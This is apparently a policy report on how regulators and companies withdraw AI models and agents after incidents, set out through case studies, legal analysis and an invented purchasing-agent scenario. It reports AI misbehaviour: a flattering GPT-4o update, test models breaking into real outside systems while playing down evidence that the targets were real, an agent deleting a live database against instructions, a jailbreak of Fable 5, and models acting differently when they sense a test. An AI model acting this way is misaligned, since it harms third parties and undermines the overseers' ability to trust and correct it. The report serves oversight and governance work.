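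With a fleet as large as Waymo's, stopping every car for a few days while engineers look for the conditions in which a fault occurs might cause several injury crashes in California. The stop could be justified if the fault might kill someone on any street. But those crashes add up every week the fleet is stopped, so the DMV should reopen the roads where the company can show that the fault does not occur, instead of waiting for a complete explanation.

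## When have AI models been withdrawn, and which laws could force an AI agent out of service?

AI companies have withdrawn models voluntarily, and governments have forced them to do so at least twice. Italy's privacy regulator did it in 2023, and the US Commerce Department did it in June 2026. Neither used a law written for dangerous AI. The European Union now has such a law, although many of its duties do not apply yet. The AI safety laws of California, New York and Illinois require companies to report serious incidents, but they do not appear to let any official stop a model.

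An AI agent relies on a model to choose each step, so if a company withdraws the model, every agent that runs on it must stop or switch to another model. Model withdrawals are therefore the closest precedent for withdrawing agents.

### A flattering update to ChatGPT

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to make impulsive decisions.

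By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see from early use that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, and the process took about 24 hours, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). On Tuesday OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that all free users were back on the old version and that paid users would follow, as quoted in Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*.

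OpenAI rolled back the GPT‑4o update without a regulator's involvement. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so a company can replace a model in about a day for far more people than any robotaxi fleet carries. OpenAI could move this fast because the fault was new and it still had an earlier version without the fault. A rollback would not have helped Cruise if its older software also pulled over after a side collision.

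Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but its automated tests looked good and the users in a small trial liked the update. OpenAI had no test for flattery. One likely cause of the problem was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can reward agreeable answers. The trial measured whether users liked the model, so it was badly suited to detecting that the model was too agreeable.

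### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to immediately stop processing Italian users' personal data. It cited a data leak ten days earlier, the lack of a legal basis for training on personal data, and the absence of age checks. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. In April the authority published a list of conditions, and OpenAI restored the service on 28 April after making changes.

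The order concerned privacy, not dangerous behaviour, but it worked much like an immediate DMV order. The authority acted first, within its own territory, and lifted the order once the company had responded. Unlike the DMV, the authority told the public what the company had to do.

### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released two models on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse. Claude Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, available only to selected partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for defending software against attack.

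Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the company now needed a licence to give any foreign person access to either model, anywhere in the world. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

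The letter gave no details of the government's concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The trigger was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

The two sides disagree about how serious the jailbreak was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said it made a "cyber weapon" operable. Sacks also said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and the vulnerabilities minor. It later tested several other models, including much weaker ones, and reported that all of them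 could produce the same demonstration.

If Anthropic's tests are right, the order prevented very little, because an attacker could have used another model. As in the comparison between robotaxis and human drivers, the benefit of a withdrawal depends on what people use instead. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but it named the models it tested, so others could check. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict rival models with similar abilities, which is hard to explain if the danger was as grave as Sacks described.

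The best argument for the order is that the government had to decide before anyone could finish such tests. A robotaxi that stays on the road for another day may injure someone, but a model that helps criminals find flaws in widely used software could do damage in many places at once, and they would keep what they had learned even if it were later withdrawn. That risk would justify a halt of a few days. But the controls stayed in place for 18 days, and engineers could have tested the disputed facts quickly.

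### How Anthropic got its models back

The government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 became available again worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

In the meantime, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks harmful ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that it blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, Anthropic wrote, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. That assessment makes the order look less necessary.

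Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to future models, tell it quickly about serious jailbreaks, and set aside computing power for its research. These promises have little to do with repairing one fault. According to the law firm Spencer Fane, the Commerce Department reserved the right to reimpose controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, but set no criteria for doing so. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the result a fragile truce.

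California's rules for reinstating a permit are also vague, but they at least tie the decision to the deficiencies that led to the suspension. Anthropic had to negotiate its return with a department that had no such limit on what it could ask for.

### Whether export law fits

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company immediately, without the usual public rulemaking. The department had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Rozenshtein considered the legal basis plausible, although the government had not published it.

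Export rules are hard to apply to hosted models because users never receive the weights, the numbers that make up the model. They send text and get text back, and export law has not traditionally treated remote use of software as an export. The US House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend the law to some remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it. According to an essay published by the Harvard Law Review, the Trump administration in May 2025 rescinded a rule that would have put model weights on the export control list.

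These arguments might have won in court, but Anthropic would have struggled to bring them. The Export Control Reform Act exempts such decisions from the law courts ordinarily use to review federal agencies, leaving mainly constitutional claims and claims that an agency has exceeded its powers. Anthropic complied and negotiated instead.

The order covered only foreign nationals, but every American user lost access too. A regulator can bar Waymo from freeways because the company always knows which road a car is on. A narrow order against an AI agent would similarly have to use a limit that the AI company can check, such as a tool, a type of task or a customer account.

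Customers had no warning. The law firm Greenberg Traurig pointed out that some had built the models into internal tools and autonomous agents that send data to a model automatically. Security specialists complained in a public letter that the controls took the best tools away from defenders, according to iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*. A passenger can take another car when a robotaxi is withdrawn, but a company whose agent has stopped halfway through a task may have to find out what the agent had finished.

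### Requests that companies find hard to refuse

On 26 June OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. By 8 July the administration had approved a broad launch. Nobody had formally ordered OpenAI to wait, much as the California DMV had only asked Cruise to halve its fleet in 2023, but OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to a licensing system, even though the president's executive order of 2 June disclaimed any licensing requirement. It accepts that the action against Anthropic "may have been legitimate" and that Congress may need to create a temporary power to restrict models, with disclosure and court review. It objects mainly to secrecy. The administration reportedly completed its "voluntary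 framework" for frontier models (the most capable ones) in early August. It still had not published the framework in October, when Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models it covered.

Secrecy matters more here because the government was already in a bitter dispute with Anthropic. The Defense Department had tried to blacklist the company, and a court later struck the blacklisting down, according to Faegre Drinker's *Artificial Intelligence Briefing* (2026). Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the June decision arbitrary and said it was hard to tell whether it was a safety measure or an attempt to crush a disliked company. With published criteria, people could have checked the decision against them, though some suspicion would have remained.

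### Models that entered real systems during tests

In the summer of 2026, companies were testing how well their models could carry out cyberattacks, and the models got into outsiders' computer systems. These incidents look more like a robotaxi driving where it should not.

Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, publicly disclosed the first of these incidents on 16 July, saying it had found and contained an autonomous agent inside its systems. Five days later, Hugging Face and OpenAI jointly attributed the intrusion to GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased OpenAI model, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*.

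On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic wrote that it had found the incidents by searching 141,006 test runs. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a mistake in an outside partner's test environment had left them connected. In August Anthropic discovered that its search had missed some runs, which contained a fourth incident that had happened in January. It disclosed this incident in September, about eight months later.

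The UK's AI Security Institute reported another incident on 4 August. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test in which the institute had deliberately allowed internet access. Meta and Google then confirmed incidents of their own, as reported in CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

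None of these companies is known to have withdrawn a released model as a result. Anthropic tightened its test environments, added monitoring and set new requirements for partners. It also hired METR, which evaluates AI systems, to investigate independently, and gave it access to staff and records.

One reasonable argument for leaving the models in service is that the fault lay in the test and that closing the internet connection fixed it. The tests ran without the safeguards that ordinary customers' models have, and the models had been told to attack something. Anthropic calculated that Fable 5's classifiers would have blocked the three incidents it had studied in depth.

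But the evidence also points to a fault in the models. In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had apparently believed they were attacking a simulation. It withdrew that judgement in September because it now thought the models had played down evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic was most worried about Mythos 5, which took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time in a simulated version of one incident, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models.

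A regulator relying on the company's July account would have closed the case as a configuration error. To its credit, the company corrected itself within six weeks, which compares well with Cruise. But it had the most to lose, and outsiders could not easily have challenged its first explanation.

In June, the government forced Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline over a jailbreak that had caused no known harm. But when Anthropic revealed that Mythos 5 had broken into real systems, no agency is known to have restricted it or Fable 5, which is built on the same model. Fable 5's safeguards may well justify leaving it unrestricted. When one Waymo car fails, the DMV can ask whether other cars with the same software are safe, but no US agency is clearly responsible for asking this about AI models.

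To look for similar incidents, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million records of its models at work and used Claude to review the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged. It found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. A company that keeps such records can check for other cases of a fault, though here the review relied on one of the company's own models.

### Agents already in customers' hands

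No regulator is known to have ordered a deployed AI agent out of service because of what it did. Companies have tended to change the product and keep selling it. In July 2025, for example, Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's live database despite instructions to change nothing. Replit responded by separating test databases from live ones.

A lack of incidents does not explain this. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that the AI Incident Database added 148 incident IDs between May and July 2026, though these cover all kinds of AI and many would not justify a withdrawal. But an agent's mistake often harms a single customer, who complains to the supplier or goes to court, and there is no permit for an agency to suspend.

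The table compares the main cases.

| Case | Trigger | Who decided | Speed | Breadth | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy, March 2023 | Privacy concerns, including a data leak | Italy's data protection authority | 10 days after the leak | Users in Italy | 28 April, after changes |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Flattery and validation of harmful impulses | OpenAI | Rollback began 3 days after the rollout ended | All ChatGPT users of the model | Users got the earlier version back |
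| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | A reported jailbreak | US Commerce Department | 3 days after release | All users worldwide | Partly on 26 June, more widely on 1 July |
| Incidents during tests, 2026 | Models entered outsiders' systems | — | — | No known withdrawal of a released model | — |

### What the EU can order

The EU's AI Act gives regulators the powers closest to the DMV's. The duties it sets depend on what a system is used for. A system is high-risk if it is used for certain sensitive purposes, such as hiring, credit scoring or running critical infrastructure, or as a safety component of a regulated product. An agent that screens job applicants would usually count as high-risk, while one that books holidays would not.

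Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. Article 73 requires the provider to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning about it, within 10 days if someone has died, and within two days if the incident has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. Businesses that use a high-risk system must suspend their use of it and tell the provider and the authorities if they have reason to think it endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

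These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone the rules for high-risk systems. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their purpose, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. Until December 2027, a company whose hiring agent goes wrong in Europe has no duty under Article 20 to withdraw it.

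Under Article 79, a national authority that has sufficient reason to think an AI system presents a risk evaluates whether the system complies with the Act. If the system does not comply, the authority can tell the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. If the company does not, the authority can ban or restrict the system in its own country. This power already exists, but it will have limited use against agents until the postponed duties apply, because an authority cannot find a breach of those duties before then.

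The European Commission supervises the general-purpose models that AI agents run on. Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, it can ask a provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. This is formally a request, but the Commission can fine a provider for refusing, by up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Its enforcement powers over these models have applied since 2 August 2026. Of all the laws described here, this one could most directly take a model, and every agent running on it, out of service across the EU.

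CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the Commission can also designate smaller models that pose a systemic risk, and that the EU's list of risks includes large-scale manipulation and violations of rights. American bills focus on mass casualties and enormous financial losses.

No order can fully withdraw a model once its developer has published the weights, because anyone may have a copy. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls on such models can still work at certain chokepoints. For instance, an authority might stop hosting companies from running a dangerous model.

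### What the American states can order

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

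New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and shortens the reporting period to 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and will also require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

All three laws should help officials find out about serious failures, but none appears to let them suspend a model afterwards. A state could still ask a court for an injunction under general laws, such as those on public nuisance or consumer protection, but it would have to build the case from scratch.

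The laws also leave out much of what agents are likely to do wrong. Under California's SB 53, a model's escape from its developer's control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Anthropic's models broke into several companies' systems without physically hurting anyone, so the law probably didn't require Anthropic to report the incidents. None of these laws regulate the thousands of ordinary businesses that build agents on somebody else's model.

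### Who has to prove what

In California, the DMV can stop robotaxis immediately and hold the hearing afterwards. A draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, and that Politico published on 16 October 2026, would have required a hearing before an AI model could be stopped.

Under Anthropic's leaked draft AI safety bill, no agency except the Commerce Department could suspend a model, and the department would first have to persuade a federal court that there was a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

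The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators, and it would have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, users and the public. According to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026), the critic Nathan Calvin noted that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model in use. The draft would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending models because of catastrophic risks, so in some cases a dangerous model would have become harder to stop than it is now.

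The table shows how far apart the systems are.

| Power | What the authority must show | When the company is heard |
|---|---|---|
| California DMV, immediate order | A ground such as an imminent hazard, which can be severe injury to one person | Afterwards |
| Export-control letter | No published safety standard | No guaranteed hearing |
| EU AI Act | A breach of the Act or, for general-purpose models, a need for the measure | Normally beforehand, or afterwards in an emergency |
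| Anthropic's draft bill | Imminent risk of a catastrophe, proved to a court | Before any order |

None of the robotaxi incidents would have come near the draft's thresholds. Cruise's car injured one woman, and Waymo's cars in work zones hit nobody. The June jailbreak probably wouldn't have met the thresholds either, if other models could really do the same. An agent that deleted the records of a hundred small businesses would cause far less than $1 billion in damage. The draft was meant for catastrophes, so it would leave ordinary failures of agents to other laws.

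There are good reasons to make the government go to court first. A single order can cut off hundreds of millions of people, as one did in June, and the officials who issue it may dislike the company or want something from it. Anthropic had just experienced this, and Hashim reads the draft as the work of a company protecting itself from a capricious government. A judge is harder to pressure than an agency head. There is also a constitutional argument, because American law generally expects an official who wants to suppress speech to go to court promptly and bear the burden of proof. Courts have not settled whether model weights are speech, but *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that any system for licensing them should include free-speech protections anyway.

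The case for acting first is that an agency that has to prove an imminent catastrophe before it can stop a model may need evidence that only the developer has, and the model keeps running in the meantime. Under the draft, independent evaluators would have had 72 hours to report an imminent risk, and the department would then have had to prepare its own case.

Suppose a shutdown costs a developer and its customers $20 million a day, and a court needs ten days to decide. Stopping the model during the case would cost $200 million. If the danger is an attack that would do $1 billion of damage, stopping first is worthwhile only if the chance of an attack in those ten days is above 20%. For an attack that would do $100 billion of damage, the threshold falls to 0.2%. These figures are invented, but they show why an agency should not need the same proof for every catastrophe, and should be able to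 order a short halt on weaker evidence when the possible harm is greater.

That reasoning supports only a short stop, because after ten days the evidence should be better and the harm from the shutdown keeps growing. The DMV's procedure fits this fairly well because it guarantees a company a hearing within weeks. The export-control letter took effect quickly but provided no hearing. Anthropic's draft did provide one, but its process was slower.

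Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the draft bill's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and would change. He also said the draft put the company's earlier proposals into legislative language, as quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Those proposals, in Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, called for governments to have the legal authority to block dangerous deployments. The draft included that authority, but set the burden of proof so high that the government could seldom have used it in time.

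The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would require outside evaluators to be licensed, which Anthropic's draft would not. The AI Kill Switch Act was proposed after the summer's break-ins. Neither bill had become law by early December, so a letter under export rules was still the quickest known way for the US government to take an AI agent's model offline.

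## How could withdrawal after an incident work for AI agents?

After an AI agent causes an incident, its provider could withdraw only the permission involved, such as the right to place orders, and let the agent continue its other work. Researchers have proposed most of the tools this would need, including graded restrictions, identifiers for agents and rules about which records to keep. The robotaxi cases suggest adding limits written down in advance, a tougher response when a repair fails, and a rule that the provider can't decide alone whether to restore the permission. The comparison is weakest for harm already done, because stopping an agent leaves its orders, messages and deletions in place, and some of these keep causing harm until someone reverses them.

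*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes five kinds of restriction that a developer could impose on a model after release: blocking certain users, limiting how much anyone uses the model, removing features, forbidding some uses, or shutting the model down. The paper is about catastrophic risks from the most capable models and was written before many businesses used agents, but the same measures would suit more ordinary failures.

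### What to withdraw

| What the company withdraws | What stops | Closest robotaxi counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| One customer's deployment | The agent at one firm | Stopping one car |
| A tool permission | One kind of action at every customer | Barring the fleet from freeways |
| The agent product | Everything the agent does for every customer | Suspending the company's permits |
| A model version | Every agent that runs on it, including other companies' products | None, unless several taxi companies shared the same driving software |

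A customer can switch off its own deployment, the agent's provider can change permissions or stop the product, and the model's developer can withdraw a version. The right choice depends on where the fault is. If one firm gave its agent the wrong spending limit, there is no reason to cut off other customers, but if the model misreads a common type of document, every customer is at risk.

A company can stop the right agent only if it can find it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposed an identifier for each agent instance, meaning the model together with the tools, memory and history it has for a particular user. The identifier would work like an aircraft's tail number. It could also link an agent to any sub-agents it creates to do parts of a task. Without that link, a company might stop the main agent and leave its sub-agents running.

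### A written operating envelope

The DMV could close freeways to Waymo and leave city streets open because the permit listed types of road separately. An agent would need a similar document, an operating envelope, that lists the tools and accounts it may use, the data it may read, how much it may spend, and which actions need a person's approval. The provider could then withdraw one permission without working out during an emergency what the agent had been allowed to do.

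Current designs include parts of this. Chan and colleagues proposed certificates that an issuer can revoke and that state which tools an agent can use and how much autonomy it has. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) describes a security agent that may take only reversible actions by itself, such as isolating an email. It needs a person's authorisation to wipe data, and it must write a script for reversing each action it proposes. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) also requires explicit authorisation for actions that nobody can compensate for.

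Deciding which actions are reversible is difficult. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sorted 536 tools that agents can call into five classes, from R0 for tools that only read to R4, which includes sending content to outsiders. They put 333 tools in R0 and 115 in R4. Sufi then reviewed a sample with an AI system's help, and only 75 of the 148 new ratings matched the original ones. Most of the other new ratings were stricter. So a provider and a regulator could easily disagree in good faith about the same envelope.

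Limits on single tools also miss dangerous combinations. An agent may need to read confidential files and visit websites, but doing one after the other could leak the files. Using records of past agent runs, Waghmare and Sufi tested a rule that requires approval before an agent that has read data uses a tool that could send data out, unless the destination is on an approved list. The rule would have flagged the harmful action in all 29 attacks they could trace to a specific action, compared with 18 for a simpler rule based on whether a tool reads or writes. Across 1,209 harmless runs, it would have required 1,904 approvals, only nine more than the simpler rule.

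All 11 extra detections came from treating a web visit as a possible leak, so the result may not apply to other kinds of attack. But it suggests that an envelope can cover sequences of actions without sending users too many approval requests.

### Graded triggers

O'Brien and colleagues recommended that developers set thresholds in advance, low for mild measures such as filtering outputs and high for a shutdown. Software should apply a measure automatically when people would react too slowly. In 2012, for example, faulty trading software cost the firm Knight Capital $440 million in under an hour. In other cases a person should decide, because an automatic system that reacts to false alarms interrupts customers unnecessarily. Staff who see too many false alarms also start to ignore them.

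The Waymo and Cruise cases suggest two more triggers: a failure that recurs after a repair and an untrue or incomplete report. Both are reasons to trust the company less, so they should lead to a tougher response than the original failure would. The table combines the proposals with these lessons.

| Trigger | Response | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| One customer's agent acts outside its envelope, and the action is reversible | Pause that permission for that customer | Proposal: low thresholds for mild measures |
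| Agents at several customers make the same error | Pause the permission for all customers | Inference from robotaxi fleets that share software |
| Harm is irreversible or spreading quickly | Stop the product, automatically if necessary | Proposal: automatic shutdown when people are too slow |
| The failure recurs after a repair | Withdraw the permission until an outsider has checked the next repair | Inference from Waymo's freeway order |
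| The company misreports the incident | Withdraw more than the known fault requires | Inference from Cruise's suspension |

The last response has a safety purpose, though it may look like a punishment. A narrow withdrawal relies on the company's own account of how far the fault extends.

### The order of operations

For an ordinary malfunction, the provider could work through six steps.

1. **Stop new tasks.** The provider freezes the queue so that the agent starts nothing else.
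2. **Bring running tasks to a safe state.** A robotaxi makes a stable stop. An agent that halts between two steps may have paid for goods without recording the purchase, so the provider has to decide beforehand where each type of task can safely stop.
3. **Revoke credentials.** The provider cancels the passwords, keys and tokens that let the agent act.
4. **Preserve logs.** Engineers copy the records before anyone changes the system.
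5. **Restore an earlier version,** if the newer one caused the fault.
6. **Notify those affected.** In practice this should start as soon as the provider knows who they are, because a supplier can cancel an order more easily before it ships the goods.

If an attacker may be controlling the agent, the provider should revoke its credentials first, even though this will stop some tasks halfway. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent security, lists revocation first, followed by blocking outgoing traffic, freezing queues and taking snapshots. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that replacing the model may not end the incident, because the fault may be in the agent's memory, plug-ins or startup instructions. It recommends rebuilding these from clean sources.

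An agent's memory can cause problems even without an attacker. If an agent saved a false claim and has relied on it since, deleting the entry doesn't remove the conclusions the agent drew from it. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) therefore treats blocking a harmful event, repairing the faulty record and repairing whatever followed from it as separate outcomes.

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, listed what investigators need besides a record of the agent's actions: the prompts, any outside information the agent received, its written reasoning, the exact software version, and the state of each tool before and after use. They also asked developers to keep change logs, which show whether a recent update introduced the fault. In 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, but some Anthropic and OpenAI customers had agreements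 that the companies would store nothing. Ezell and colleagues suggested keeping records longer when an agent makes purchases or helps with financial decisions.

The agent must not be able to alter the records of its activity. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) argues that companies should protect the systems that keep these records as carefully as any other critical security system.

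After preserving the logs, the provider can use them to reverse what the agent did. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes software that undoes a failed task's actions from a log, starting with the most recent. That order makes sense because later actions often depend on earlier ones. *Always-On Agents* (2026) warns that an agent restarted from saved memory may repeat actions, such as a payment, that it took after the memory was saved. In *AIR* (2026), the system finishes by writing a new rule to block the same failure in future.

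### Who decides, and who reviews

Somebody has to be able to stop the agent without waiting for a meeting. In one case that Rein cites, OpenAI's monitoring flagged an agent's misbehaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours.

O'Brien and colleagues describe an invented emergency in which a model misbehaves overnight and the leader of the security team shuts it down while the chief executive is asleep. They also cite the cord on Toyota's production lines that lets any worker stop the line. For agents, a duty engineer at the provider could have authority to remove a permission from all customers, and each customer could stop its own agent at any time. A regulator would need to step in only if the provider refused or could not be trusted, much as the DMV orders a company to stop cars that the agency cannot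 stop itself.

Someone outside the company should review its decision about whether to keep an AI agent running after an incident. The day after Cruise's crash, its chief executive and chief operating officer decided to keep its cars on the road. In vaccine trials, either the company or an independent safety board can pause the trial after a participant falls ill. The board then investigates and recommends whether to restart, and regulators can accept its advice or ask for more information.

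An independent reviewer could confirm, narrow or lift an agent's withdrawal within a few days. The DMV has up to 21 days to hold a hearing, but many businesses could not wait that long for an agent they use every hour. A reviewer with complete logs could reconstruct an incident quickly, but few people can do this work yet. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) predicts that insurers will hire specialist firms to contain misbehaving agents, as they already hire such firms after cyberattacks, but calls the technical capacity "nascent".

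### An invented example: orders nobody approved

Suppose 2,000 firms use the same purchasing agent. Each day, at each firm, it places 10 orders and does 30 other jobs, such as comparing prices and checking invoices. Over a ten-hour working day, that averages 2,000 orders and 6,000 other jobs an hour across all the firms.

At 08:00 on a Tuesday the provider releases version 8. By 11:00 the agent has placed 36 unauthorised orders at 12 firms, worth $5,000 each, or $180,000 in total. These are only 0.6% of the morning's orders, so the agent's average record still looks good. But unauthorised orders are arriving at 12 an hour, and the provider does not yet know why.

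The provider can shut the agent down, remove its payment rights or return to version 7. If the provider removes only the payment rights, suppliers may still accept the agent's orders on credit, and the firms may then owe the money. The provider therefore also has to remove the right to place orders, so that the agent can draft an order but a person has to approve it.

The table compares the options over the next ten working hours. It assumes the following:

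- Approving an order takes a person three minutes, and people miss 5% of the wrong ones.
- Without the agent, an order takes 15 minutes and any other job takes five.
- A rollback takes two hours, during which version 8 keeps running.
- Version 7 has an older fault that makes it pay twice for one order in every 2,000, at $5,000 a time.

| Response at 11:00 | Losses prevented | Losses that remain | Service lost | Extra staff time |
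|---|---|---|---|---|
| No action | $0 | $600,000 | None | None |
| Full shutdown | $600,000 | $0 | All 80,000 jobs | 10,000 hours |
| Remove ordering and payment rights | $570,000 | $30,000 | People must approve 20,000 orders | 1,000 hours |
| Version rollback | $440,000 | $160,000 | Only version 8's improvements | None |
| Remove those rights, then restore them after a rollback at 13:00 | $554,000 | $46,000 | People must approve 4,000 orders | 200 hours |

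If staff time costs $40 an hour, a full shutdown costs customers $400,000, which is less than doing nothing but far more than any other response. Removing the rights costs $70,000, including the cost of wrong orders that people miss. A rollback alone costs $160,000, and combining the two costs $54,000.

The rollback figures hold only if version 8 caused the incident. If a supplier has changed its documents in a way that causes errors in every version, returning to version 7 will not prevent more of them. Removing the agent's ordering rights is the better first move because it works whatever the cause, provided that the agent has no other way to place an order.

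For the same reason, the provider should not restore the rights as soon as version 7 is running. Suppose there is a 30% chance that version 8 did not cause the incident, and engineers expect to know whether it did by 15:00. Keeping human approval for those two extra hours would cost $8,000 in staff time and prevent an average loss of about $34,000.

The response might then run as follows.

| Time | Action |
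|---|---|
| 10:20 | A customer reports an order that nobody approved |
| 10:50 | A search of the logs finds similar orders at 12 firms |
| 11:00 | The duty engineer removes ordering and payment rights at all 2,000 firms |
| 11:10 | Engineers copy the logs to a store that the agent cannot change |
| 11:30 | The provider tells the 12 firms and asks their suppliers to hold the orders |
| 13:00 | Version 7 is running everywhere, and people still approve each order |
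| 15:00 | Engineers find that version 8 treats one supplier's renewal quotes as approved orders |
| 15:30 | Version 8 returns, with human approval only at the 300 firms that use this supplier |
| Next morning | An independent reviewer receives the logs and the provider's explanation |

The change at 15:30 is worthwhile because version 7's double payments cost $50,000 a day, while human approval costs $36,000. Approval at 300 firms takes 150 staff hours a day, which cost $6,000, and the wrong orders that people miss cost another $30,000.

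None of these steps resolves the 36 orders from the morning. Suppose suppliers cancel 20 without charge, take back 10 for a 20% fee, and refuse to take back 6 because they have already custom-made the goods. The firms still lose $40,000, and someone has to decide whether the firms or the provider should bear that loss.

### The test for return

The provider now wants the agent to place orders without approval at the remaining 300 firms. California's rules set no fixed test for lifting a suspension. For agents, a regulator or independent reviewer could publish the conditions for lifting each withdrawal soon after it happens.

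The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) paused its riskiest tests after agents acted against real people during one of its cyber tests. It named three changes it would make before resuming them: tighter control of internet access, live monitoring, and a reassessment of how it designed the tests. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute made these changes and could resume most testing about two months after it disclosed the incident. The conditions were public, but the institute itself judged whether it had met them.

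A return test for an agent should include the original incident and many variations on it. *SoK* recommends turning each incident into regression tests that engineers run on every later version. The provider also has to check that the repair has not made the agent worse at something else. O'Brien and colleagues want outside auditors involved and an "extremely high bar" for any model that has shown it can cause a catastrophe.

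Agents can gather evidence much faster than cars. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one order in 10,000 is unauthorised, the provider needs about 30,000 consecutive authorised orders. The 2,000 firms place that many in a day and a half. But if only 1% of orders involve a renewal quote, 200 orders a day test the repair, and reaching 30,000 would take 150 working days. Showing that fewer than one in 1,000 of these orders is unauthorised would still take 15 working days.

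The provider will therefore want to test the agent on invented renewal quotes. Unlike a robotaxi, the agent may recognise the test and behave better than it would at work.

A model that suspects it is being tested may not behave differently, but Anthropic's audit of its model Claude Mythos 5.2 found that test awareness shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the company said little about how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. Without that information, nobody can tell how far to discount a good test result.

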